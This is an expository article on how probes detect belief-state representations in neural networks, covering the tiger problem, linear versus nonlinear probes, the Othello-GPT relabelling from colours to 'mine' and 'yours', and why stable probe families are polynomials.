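# Belief representations that probes miss by testing the wrong coordinates

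## What is a belief state, and how does one probe a network for it?

A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, given everything an agent has observed and done so far. A hidden state is a fact that matters to the agent but it cannot see directly, such as the disease behind a patient's symptoms or a robot's position in a building where many corridors look alike. Operations researchers worked out the mathematics of belief states in the 1960s and 1970s to plan under this kind of uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers now look for belief states inside trained neural networks, usually with a probe, which is a small model they train to predict a chosen quantity from the numbers the network computes internally.

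When a probe for a belief fails, the network may lack the belief, or it may represent it in a form the probe cannot read. Telling these cases apart requires being precise about what a belief is and what a probe measures.

### Updating a belief

The standard formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, which *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought from operations research into artificial intelligence. The world is in one of a set of states. When the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the new state. Rewards depend on the state and the action.

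Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o. Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observing o on arrival in s′. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief in each state s′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief to predict the probability of each state after the action. The factor O weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

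Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares, where the third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. An agent that starts out equally unsure between squares 1, 2 and 4 moves east and does not see the goal. Before this observation, the goal square had a third of the probability. The observation rules that square out, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the agent is fairly confident that it is at the east end even though every square it has seen looked the same.

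A belief state computed in this way is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps all the information in the history about the quantity of interest, here the current state. Other summaries can also be sufficient. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) defines a summary as sufficient if the agent can update it from its last value, the last action and the new observation, and if it gives the same probabilities for the current state and the next observation as the full history would. The full history trivially meets this definition, though it grows without limit. The belief state also meets it, as do the belief's logits (the unnormalised logarithms of its probabilities), which *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses as the memory of a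 reinforcement-learning agent.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also give a problem small enough to work through by hand. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. It receives +10 for opening the door with the reward, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. Once it opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger placed at random.

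The tiger stays put while the agent listens, so the order of the growls makes no difference. Each growl on the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl on the right divides them by the same number. Let d be the number of growls heard on the left minus the number heard on the right. Starting from even odds, the belief that the tiger is on the left is

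b = 1 ÷ (1 + (0.15/0.85)ᵈ)

| d | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected immediate reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Negative values of d mirror these. After one growl, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening a door still has a negative expected reward because the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the size of the reward for avoiding it. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side leads by two growls, then open the other door.

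Kaelbling and colleagues turned this policy into a small machine that tracks the lead and stores no probabilities. The machine needs only d from the past, at least until the lead is large enough for it to discard the rest. The belief that corresponds to a given d depends on how reliable the growls are. If they were right only 65% of the time, a lead of two would give a belief of about 0.78, and the optimal agent would wait for a lead of five. The conversion from count to belief can therefore be built into the rule that picks the action instead of being stored in the agent's memory.

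### What a probe measures

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its contribution to the main running vector, called the residual stream. To build a probe, a researcher freezes the network, records its activations on many inputs, labels each input with the quantity of interest, and trains a separate small model to predict the label from the activations. The probe's target is the label written in particular coordinates.

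Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the kind of probe that most later work uses. Their probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations at one layer, W and b are the probe's own weights and constants (this b is unrelated to the belief), and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities over classes. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, because probes take measurements without changing it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell almost continuously with depth, from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block.

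Researchers score a probe on inputs that were not used to train it. If the target is a category, the score is usually accuracy, the share of correct predictions. If the target is a number, the score is usually R², the share of the target's variance that the probe's predictions explain.

Either score depends on how the investigator defined the target. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed a language model that was moving through a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. On states held out from training, and before the model began reasoning, the probes were right every time about whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. They identified the agent's exact cell, out of 39 walkable ones, only 34.8% of the time, but their guess was within one step of it 95.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the exact-cell score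 would badly underestimate what the activations contain.

A probe for a belief state must predict a whole probability distribution. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a source with three hidden states. Because they had designed the source, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact belief an ideal observer would hold after each input. They then fitted a probe that predicted the three probabilities from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream, using a weighted sum plus a constant for each. The true beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the probe's predictions reproduced it. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed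 to the centre of the triangle, so the original fit was not an accident of projecting many dimensions onto a few.

### Why investigators prefer linear probes

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, followed by a softmax when it classifies. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, can first transform the activations nonlinearly. Linear probes are easier to train because their training problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. The main reason to prefer them, though, is that a strong probe may compute the answer itself. If a network merely recorded the tiger's growls in order, a powerful probe could learn to count them and apply Bayes' rule, and would then output a belief that the network had never computed.

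Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself rather than read from the network. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that a probe could learn only by memorising it. On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the nonlinear one 92.8%. The gap between the two tasks, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control task, so it mostly helped the probe memorise. The linear probe still memorised most of the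 random tags, so using linear probes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about a property. Any probe gives a lower bound on that amount, so the best-scoring probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. This argument is sound for mutual information, but as they point out, a network's activations can hold no more information about a property than its input did. In the tiger problem, the raw list of growls, the count d and the probability b carry the same information about where the tiger is, so mutual information cannot distinguish an agent that has computed its belief from one that has only stored the growls.

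Finding belief information in a network's memory tells us more when the memory is too small to store the full history. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found that as recurrent networks learned to act, the mutual information between their hidden states and the beliefs relevant to control increased. This is evidence that the networks retained information about those beliefs, regardless of how they encoded it.

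A high score from a linear probe can also mislead. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation with two underlying variables and found that a linear probe reached an R² close to 1 on an untrained random network only about 100 units wide. With enough random features, almost any smooth quantity can be read out linearly. Shai and colleagues' checks across training therefore matter, because they showed that the fractal was absent at the start and emerged gradually.

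### The coordinates that theory leaves open

Coordinates are the numbers used to describe a belief, such as probabilities, logits or counts. A change from one set of coordinates to another that loses no information is called a reparameterization. Every probe needs a target expressed in some set of coordinates, and for beliefs researchers usually choose probabilities.

Theory gives limited support for that choice. Classical results show that an agent can act optimally by using its belief state, but not that it must have one. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite and confident bets, an agent whose memory merges them must lose on at least one. An agent that performs well on average must therefore keep such histories distinct in memory. Nayebi also showed that any two memories that draw no further distinctions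 are equivalent up to an invertible recoding. Good performance thus determines which histories an agent must tell apart, but not how its memory encodes them.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a reason to look in probability coordinates. The probability of each possible next observation is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state, so a network that predicts observations has a use for a linear readout of its belief. This argument applies to beliefs written as probabilities, but a network could make the same predictions from a count by transforming it nonlinearly at a later layer.

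If a network's activations go through an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift), a linear probe's weights can change to keep its predictions the same. Lee and Kondor (2026) proved in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under mild conditions, two language models with identical outputs have final-layer activations related by such a map. This supports using linear probes at the final layer, but the guarantee doesn't extend to earlier layers. The map from a count to a probability is also curved, so it isn't affine.

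Suppose a network has solved the tiger problem by storing d. The belief can be computed exactly from its memory, but the memory contains no number equal to the probability. As d goes from 0 to 3, the belief rises by 0.35, then 0.12, then 0.02, while a linear probe must add the same amount each time. The best straight line through the seven values of d from −3 to 3, weighted equally, gives 0.70 at d = 1, where the true belief is 0.85, and 1.09 at d = 3, which is not a valid probability. Its R² is still 0.93, so the score alone would give little sign of these errors. When the agent has one decision left, opening a door beats listening if the belief is above 0.90. At d = 2 the true belief is 0.97, but the line gives just under 0.90, so the probe would wrongly suggest that the agent should keep listening.

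A linear probe trained instead to classify which side the tiger is on would recover every belief in the table exactly from the same memory. This is because d is proportional to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and a softmax converts log-odds into probabilities. Choosing the target is rarely so easy when nobody knows the network's coordinates in advance. For example, the record of the board in a network that plays the board game Othello looked nonlinear until researchers relabelled the squares.

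## How did the Othello network's board go from nonlinear to linear?

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one straight, unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can flip distant discs in several directions, and a disc may change colour many times in a game. The list of moves determines the whole board, but recovering the board from the list requires working out which discs each move flipped.

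Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello to test whether a network that only learns to continue sequences also builds a model of the process that produces them. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Its input was a list of squares, without colours, rules or any indication that the squares form a grid. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

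### The first probes

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer. On a network with random weights, their error rate was 26.7% to 28.9%, so training the network had helped them only a little. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network but never got below 25.4% on the random one, which is good evidence that they weren't simply working out the board themselves from a record of the moves.

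Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses what the probes had found. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported a board with one square changed, then let the network finish its computation. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted the false positives and false negatives. The edit cut the average number of errors, scored against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

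The network evidently represented the board and used that representation to choose moves. Linear probes had failed to read it, so Li and colleagues concluded that it appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

That conclusion mattered outside Othello because many methods for interpreting networks assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing the board from simpler features that the network stored linearly. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

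### Neurons that fired on alternate moves

The evidence that settled the matter came from *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda's March 2023 write-up of a weekend project that took about 20 hours. Before using probes, Nanda took the first 30 moves of one game and changed only the last, which turned the square C0 from a legal next move into an illegal one (he numbers the columns from 0). He then copied individual activations from the original run into the altered run to see which would restore the network's preference for C0. Copying the activation of a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, recovered 75% of that preference.

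Next he looked at the positions where this neuron was most active. In some of them D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one, and in others the colours were reversed. The neuron seemed to respond to the first pattern when black was to move and to the second when white was. In both cases the opponent had a disc on D1 and the player to move had one on E2, so labelling the discs by player instead of colour reduced the two patterns to one. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move if C0 is empty.

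Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". As a quick test, he trained one linear probe only on positions with black to move and another only on positions with white to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own positions. The two probes had learned nearly opposite directions, so either one worked fairly well on the other's positions once he swapped its black and white answers. His task was somewhat easier than the original because he left out the first and last five moves of each game.

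Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically. They used Li and colleagues' network and a single linear probe for all moves, and changed only the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of a nonlinear probe with the old labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later repeated the comparison on the same network with fewer training positions, which is probably why its nonlinear probe did worse.

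| Labels and probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty; linear | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Black, white or empty; nonlinear | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Mine, yours or empty; linear | not tested | 99.6% | 98.6% |

Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board much more simply. They added the probe's direction for "mine" to the residual stream at each layer to turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine". This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older gradient-based edits through the nonlinear probe.

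The two kinds of edit worked about equally well, so the edits alone are no reason to prefer either set of labels. Other parts of the network provide better evidence. Some of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, use only the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others use only the opponent's. Neuron 1393 also distinguishes between the current player and the opponent.

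### Why a linear probe cannot read the colours

A little algebra shows why the old labels failed. Take one square with a disc on it. Let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Write the colour c as +1 for black and −1 for white. Then c = s·t:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | s | t | Colour c = s·t |
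|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player to move | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores s and t perfectly, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour can only compute a weighted sum of the two plus a constant, so how much it can use s depends on the correlation between s and c. Since s² is always 1, c·s = s²·t = t, and the average of c·s is the average of t. If black and white are to move equally often, this is zero. If the owner of the disc also doesn't depend on whose turn it is, the average colour is zero too, so c and s are uncorrelated and the probe gets nothing from s, even though the network stores it perfectly.

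It gets little from t either. The average of c·t equals the average of s, so knowing whose turn it is helps only if discs on that square belong to the player to move more often than to the opponent, or the reverse.

The four cases can also be drawn as the corners of a square, with the two black cases at opposite corners, so no straight line separates black from white. A line could still put three of the four on the correct side, but training wouldn't produce that line, because when the four cases are equally common, the usual loss for a linear classifier is lowest with all the weights at zero. The probe then gives even odds for every case.

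A probe with a hidden layer can compute the colour, because s·t = |s + t| − 1. The standard hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so two such units can compute the absolute value. Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned something of this kind. A probe that can multiply pairs of activations could also compute the colour. The colour is s when black is to move (t = +1) and −s when white is to move (t = −1), so Nanda's two separate probes have to learn opposite directions.

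This failure is worse than in the tiger problem, where a straight line still explained 93% of the variance in the belief. In Othello, the relation between ownership and colour reverses after every move, so the two halves of the data cancel out.

### What the 75% consists of

A linear probe can reach 75% accuracy while learning almost nothing about colour, because most of that accuracy comes from the empty squares. Outside the centre, a square is empty until someone plays there, so whether it is empty is easy to compute linearly from the moves. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention layer. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 76.5% of the time.

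Garg measured how much the activations contribute. He gave a linear predictor simple facts about each square, including whether anyone had played there, which player it was and how long ago. These facts left out flips, so they described the board as if every disc had kept its first colour. The predictor reached 76.8% accuracy on the black, white and empty labels, and 76.7% when the network's activations were added. A linear readout of colour from the activations therefore added nothing to a plain record of who had played where.

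With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the same facts gave 80.8%, and adding the activations raised this to 98.9%. The extra 18 points come from flipped discs, the part of the board that takes real computation. About 46% of the squares in Garg's sample were empty. If his linear probe for colour got all of those right, its overall score of 74.5% means it was right about only 53% of the discs.

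The share of empty squares may also help explain why the sources give different error rates for the original linear probe. Li and colleagues report 20.4%, and Nanda's post repeats that figure. The paper by Nanda and colleagues reports 25% (an accuracy of 75.0%) for the same kind of probe on the same network. Under the coin-toss calculation, accuracy is 73% on a sample with 46% empty squares and 76.5% on one with 53%, so the choice of positions alone can change the score by a few points.

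The two studies must also differ in other ways, because their results for untrained networks are much further apart. Li and colleagues' linear probes were more than 70% accurate on a random network. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty". These differences don't affect the comparison between the two sets of labels, where the gap is far larger.

### A board without uncertainty

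Nanda and colleagues describe their edits as changing the network's "belief state" about the board. In the sense of the previous section, this belief is very simple. The moves determine the board completely, so an ideal observer gives one arrangement of discs a probability of 1 and every other arrangement 0. The probes do output intermediate probabilities, but these reflect errors by the network or the probe. Othello shows that a linear probe can miss a fact when it is trained on the wrong labels, but it offers no evidence about how a network stores degrees of uncertainty, including whether it would use probabilities or log-odds.

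It's also unclear how much the network depends on the board. If it works out the legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in its layers before the correct moves do. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer from which the network's output weights would pick out the legal moves. From about move 30, roughly halfway through a game, the moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often as the game went on. The same pattern appeared when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that made the moves legal.

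A likely reason is that late in the game few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules predict legal moves well without the full board. The network still uses the board, though. When Nanda and colleagues edited the network's board in positions after move 30, the errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network uses several ways of finding legal moves at the same time.

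Nanda and colleagues also found that their probes read the board less accurately late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. It's hard to tell whether the network doesn't finish computing the board because its shortcuts are good enough, or needs the shortcuts because it can't finish.

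### Is it a model of the game or a bag of heuristics?

In a 2024 post, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics", meaning a large collection of narrow rules rather than one general procedure. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, they traced a neuron in an early layer that fires after a particular flanking move and flips the opponent's discs in the network's record of the board. Neuron 1393 also fits this description, since it deals with three squares on one diagonal.

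This reading is compatible with the linear probes, which show that the network computes a nearly complete board, while the heuristics describe how it does so. Whether the network uses a collection of narrow rules or a general procedure would matter in unfamiliar positions, where the rules may have gaps that a general procedure wouldn't.

A study by Vafa and colleagues, which Cao and colleagues also summarise, gives more reason for doubt. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move, and so to the same legal moves. A network that relied only on the board would treat these sequences alike. But Vafa and colleagues found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones,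 most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games didn't have this problem.

Cao and colleagues' interpretation of the result seems too strong for the championship network, which was never close to perfect. They take the result to mean that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and probes can decode its board almost perfectly, even if it mostly relies on memorised patterns. When Li and colleagues tested their own championship version, its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and their nonlinear probes misread at least 9.4% of its squares. One would expect a partial board and unreliable play from a network trained on 140,000 skilled games, which cover far fewer kinds of position than 20 million random ones.

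Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid probes altogether. They argued that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a network arranges the board as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but they made errors in 2.8% to 6.2% of cases when producing two moves in a row. They then fitted linear maps between the final-layer activations of different models and reported accuracies of up to 99% in matching the models' representations without supervision. They consider this much stronger evidence for a shared model of the board than the earlier probe results.

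Their method has the advantage of not needing labels chosen in advance. But close alignment at the final layer is weak evidence of a board. Lee and Kondor's result about models with identical outputs suggests that seven models trained to predict the same legal moves will align closely there whether or not they compute a board. The method also can't show whether a model stores colours or owners, since it tests for neither.

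### Are "mine" and "yours" the network's own coordinates?

Later work also supports the relative labels. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a linear probe that was 99.4% accurate after layer 5. When the study removed each square's probe directions from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what remained, the new probe scored 33%, no better than choosing at random among three labels. The network therefore doesn't seem to keep a second linear copy of the board at that layer. The test could have missed a nonlinear copy, just as the first linear probes missed the colours.

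In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested whether the linear directions share a structure. Ordinary linear probes learn 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. The probe in this paper learns one vector for each square and one for each label, and combines the two to read the board. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters against 98,304 for the linear probes. Multiplying its square and label vectors together gave almost exactly the directions that separately trained linear probes had found. Edits made with the new probe changed the network's moves as intended.

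Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure in which squares and their contents are separate objects. The saving in parameters is weaker support for this than it looks. A softmax over three labels depends only on the differences between their scores, so linear probes need only two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters in total. Dropping the redundant third direction accounts for roughly four-fifths of the saving. The rest comes from describing the 64 squares with vectors of 52 numbers, which is a modest compression.

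Nanda and colleagues warned against treating any set of labels as the natural one. Black and white had seemed the obvious choice to human observers, which Nanda and colleagues called the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Wattenberg gave an example from physics. Newton's law of gravity uses the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose a network that computes gravitational forces has a neuron whose value is that square. An investigator who probes this neuron will find a linear representation of squared distance but a nonlinear representation of distance.

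## Which changes of coordinates defeat a linear probe?

Relabelling the Othello squares changed the coordinates and raised a linear probe's accuracy on the discs from near chance to almost perfect. Some other changes make no difference to a linear probe, and others destroy so much information that no probe could recover the belief.

To tell these cases apart, we need to measure both how much information the activations carry about the target and how much of it a linear probe can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) calls the second quantity usable information and defines it, for any family of predictors, as the amount by which the activations improve the family's best prediction. Usable information equals mutual information when the family contains every possible predictor, and R² times the target's variance when the predictors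 are linear and the target is numerical.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn as much from it as from the plain text, but any realistic reader would learn nothing useful until someone decrypted it.

### Four kinds of change

Invertible affine changes of coordinates do not defeat a linear probe. Suppose a network stores p, the probability that the tiger is behind the left door, and the target is the expected reward for opening the right door. That reward is 110p − 100, so a linear probe that recovers p can also recover the reward if its output is multiplied by 110 and reduced by 100. The same holds for a vector of activations h. If h′ = Ah + k and the matrix A is invertible, then h = A⁻¹(h′ − k), so any probe w·h + c can be rewritten as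 a weighted sum of the entries of h′ plus a constant.

In practice, training usually penalises large weights, and this penalty depends on the coordinates. The effect seems to be small. Lee and Kondor took 29 coordinates from Pythia-70m, a small open language model, applied 20 random affine changes and retrained linear probes after each one. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The standard deviation of AUROC across the changes was 0.0008.

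A linear probe scores lower when the target is a curved function of what the network stores. Suppose the network stores the log-odds and the target is the probability. No straight line fits exactly, as the tiger problem showed, but the probability always rises with the log-odds, so the two are positively correlated and R² stays above zero. If the curve changes direction, R² can fall to zero. For example, if the target is how sure the agent is, whichever door it favours, then leads of +2 and −2 growls have the same target value. When positive and negative leads are equally common, the best straight line is flat.

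Multiplying a variable by another can reduce a linear probe to chance. In Othello, colour was the product of two signs, s and t. When these were independent and balanced (each equally often +1 and −1), neither helped a linear probe predict colour.

A linear probe loses much less accuracy when the variables don't average zero. Lee and Kondor encoded the width and height of a rectangle in 64 numbers, with each side drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and trained a linear probe to predict the area. It reached an R² of 0.853. If the width is ½ + a and the height is ½ + b, the area is ¼ + ½(a + b) + ab. A linear probe can capture everything except ab, which accounts for a seventh of the variance, so the highest possible R² is about 0.857, compared with zero if the target were ab alone.

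Changes that discard information defeat every probe. Suppose the network stores only which side has had more growls. Its memory is then the same after a lead of one as after a lead of three, so no probe can tell a belief of 0.85 from one of 0.995. Similarly, if the network stores s but not t, and t is independent of s and balanced, no probe can recover the product st. A linear probe for st scores at chance whether the network stores both factors or only one, so distinguishing these cases requires probing for s and t separately.

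### Models with the same outputs

Lee and Kondor tried to derive from first principles which changes of coordinates a probe should be able to handle. They imagine two language models that give identical outputs on every input. If a probe can read some property from one model, a corresponding probe should be able to read it from the other, so the question is how much the two models' activations can differ.

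Let γ(x) be the final-layer activations of the first model on input x, a vector of d numbers. The model multiplies this vector by a readout matrix Λ to get a score for each possible output. Write γ\* and Λ\* for the second model, whose final layer has the same width. Suppose that

Λ\*γ\*(x) = Λγ(x) for every input x.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G for which γ\*(x) = Gγ(x) on every input. The theorem requires that the first model's activations span all d dimensions and that both readout matrices have rank d, which means that every direction in the final layer affects some score.

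To prove this, let L be the square matrix whose rows are d linearly independent rows of Λ, and let L\* contain the rows of Λ\* for the same outputs. The rows of L\* are also linearly independent, so both matrices are invertible. Since the scores agree, L\*γ\*(x) = Lγ(x). Therefore γ\*(x) = L\*⁻¹Lγ(x), and G = L\*⁻¹L is the same for every input.

If the readout also adds a constant to each score, we can treat that constant as the weight on an extra activation that always equals 1. The same argument then also allows a shift, which makes the map affine. A softmax requires one more step, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can remove this ambiguity by subtracting one output's score from all the others, and the argument then applies to the differences.

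Before this result, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved that models of this general form are identifiable up to a linear map if the data is diverse enough, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) restated the theorem in a unified form.

The theorem means that the belief representations in two such models' final layers can't differ by a nonlinear change of coordinates. If one final layer held only the log-odds of a hypothesis, the other couldn't hold only the probability, at least when the belief takes more than two values.

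Real models' scores never match exactly, so Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the scores differ by a mean squared error of ε², some linear map matches the activations to within ε²/σ², where σ measures how strongly the second readout responds to the direction that affects it least. This requires the scores to be close, which similar probabilities don't guarantee, because two models can both give a word practically no probability while one scores it 20 points below the most likely word and the other scores it 40 points below.

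### Why the stable probes are polynomials

If a family of probes can't account for affine changes of coordinates, a property may look readable in one model and unreadable in another that differs only by such a change. Lee and Kondor therefore require that for every probe f in the family and every invertible affine map g, the family also contains f(g(x)). They also want the family to be shallow, which they take to mean that it is a finite-dimensional linear space, so every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of continuous functions.

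Apart from the family that contains only the zero function, every family that meets these two requirements consists of all polynomials up to some degree ℓ. Linear probes are the case ℓ = 1. Degree 2 adds squares of activations and products of pairs of them, and higher degrees add longer products.

The reason is easiest to see with a single activation x. If f(x) is in the family, so are the shifted function f(x + δ) and the quotient (f(x + δ) − f(x))/δ. As δ shrinks, this quotient approaches the derivative of f, which is also in the family because a finite-dimensional space contains its limits. The only finite-dimensional families closed under differentiation are built from polynomials, exponentials, sines and cosines, and products of these.

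Stretching x rules out everything but the polynomials. If eˣ is in the family, then so are e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so the family would need infinitely many dimensions. Sines and cosines are ruled out for the same reason. With several activations, mixing them adds the missing terms. For example, x₁² becomes (x₁ + x₂)², which brings in x₁x₂.

The last step also shows why a probe shouldn't be restricted to a few chosen products of activations. Lee and Kondor fitted two quadratic probes in 64 dimensions, one with every term and one with the 50 that correlated best with the target, then applied random affine changes to the activations. After they rewrote its coefficients for the new coordinates, the full probe gave the same predictions to within about 10⁻¹¹. The 50-term probe, which had to keep its original terms, fell to an average R² of −18.3, far worse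 than always predicting the mean.

The theorem is a weaker argument against neural-network probes than it might seem, because a probe with a hidden layer can also absorb an affine change by adjusting its first layer of weights. Such probes fail the other requirement, that the family be a linear space, because adding two of them generally gives a probe with twice as many hidden units. The better argument is practical, since the AUROC of a small neural network varied with a standard deviation of 0.19 when Lee and Kondor retrained probes after the 20 changes to Pythia's coordinates.

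### What degree does a probe need?

A degree-2 probe can recover the product of two signs that the network stores linearly. If u·h = s and v·h = t, the probe computes (u·h)(v·h). Squaring one weighted sum also works, because (s + t)² = 2 + 2st. Lee and Kondor embedded two random signs in 64 dimensions and tested probes on whether the signs matched. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and a quadratic probe 100%.

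A polynomial must have degree at least N to match the sign of a product of N independent, balanced signs in every case. Let π be the product and q any polynomial of lower degree. Since the square of a sign is 1, q simplifies to a sum of terms that each leave out at least one sign. When such a term is multiplied by π, the missing sign remains in the result, which therefore averages zero. The average of q·π is then also zero, so q can't match the sign of π in every case, because q·π would always be positive.

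The degree a probe needs depends on how the labels are arranged as well as on the number of stored variables. Lee and Kondor also placed 2N points around a circle and labelled them alternately positive and negative. The label changes 2N times around the circle, and the boundary of a degree-k probe can cross a circle at most 2k times, so the probe needs degree N even though the points have only two coordinates. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 performed at chance and probes of degree N scored at least 98.5%.

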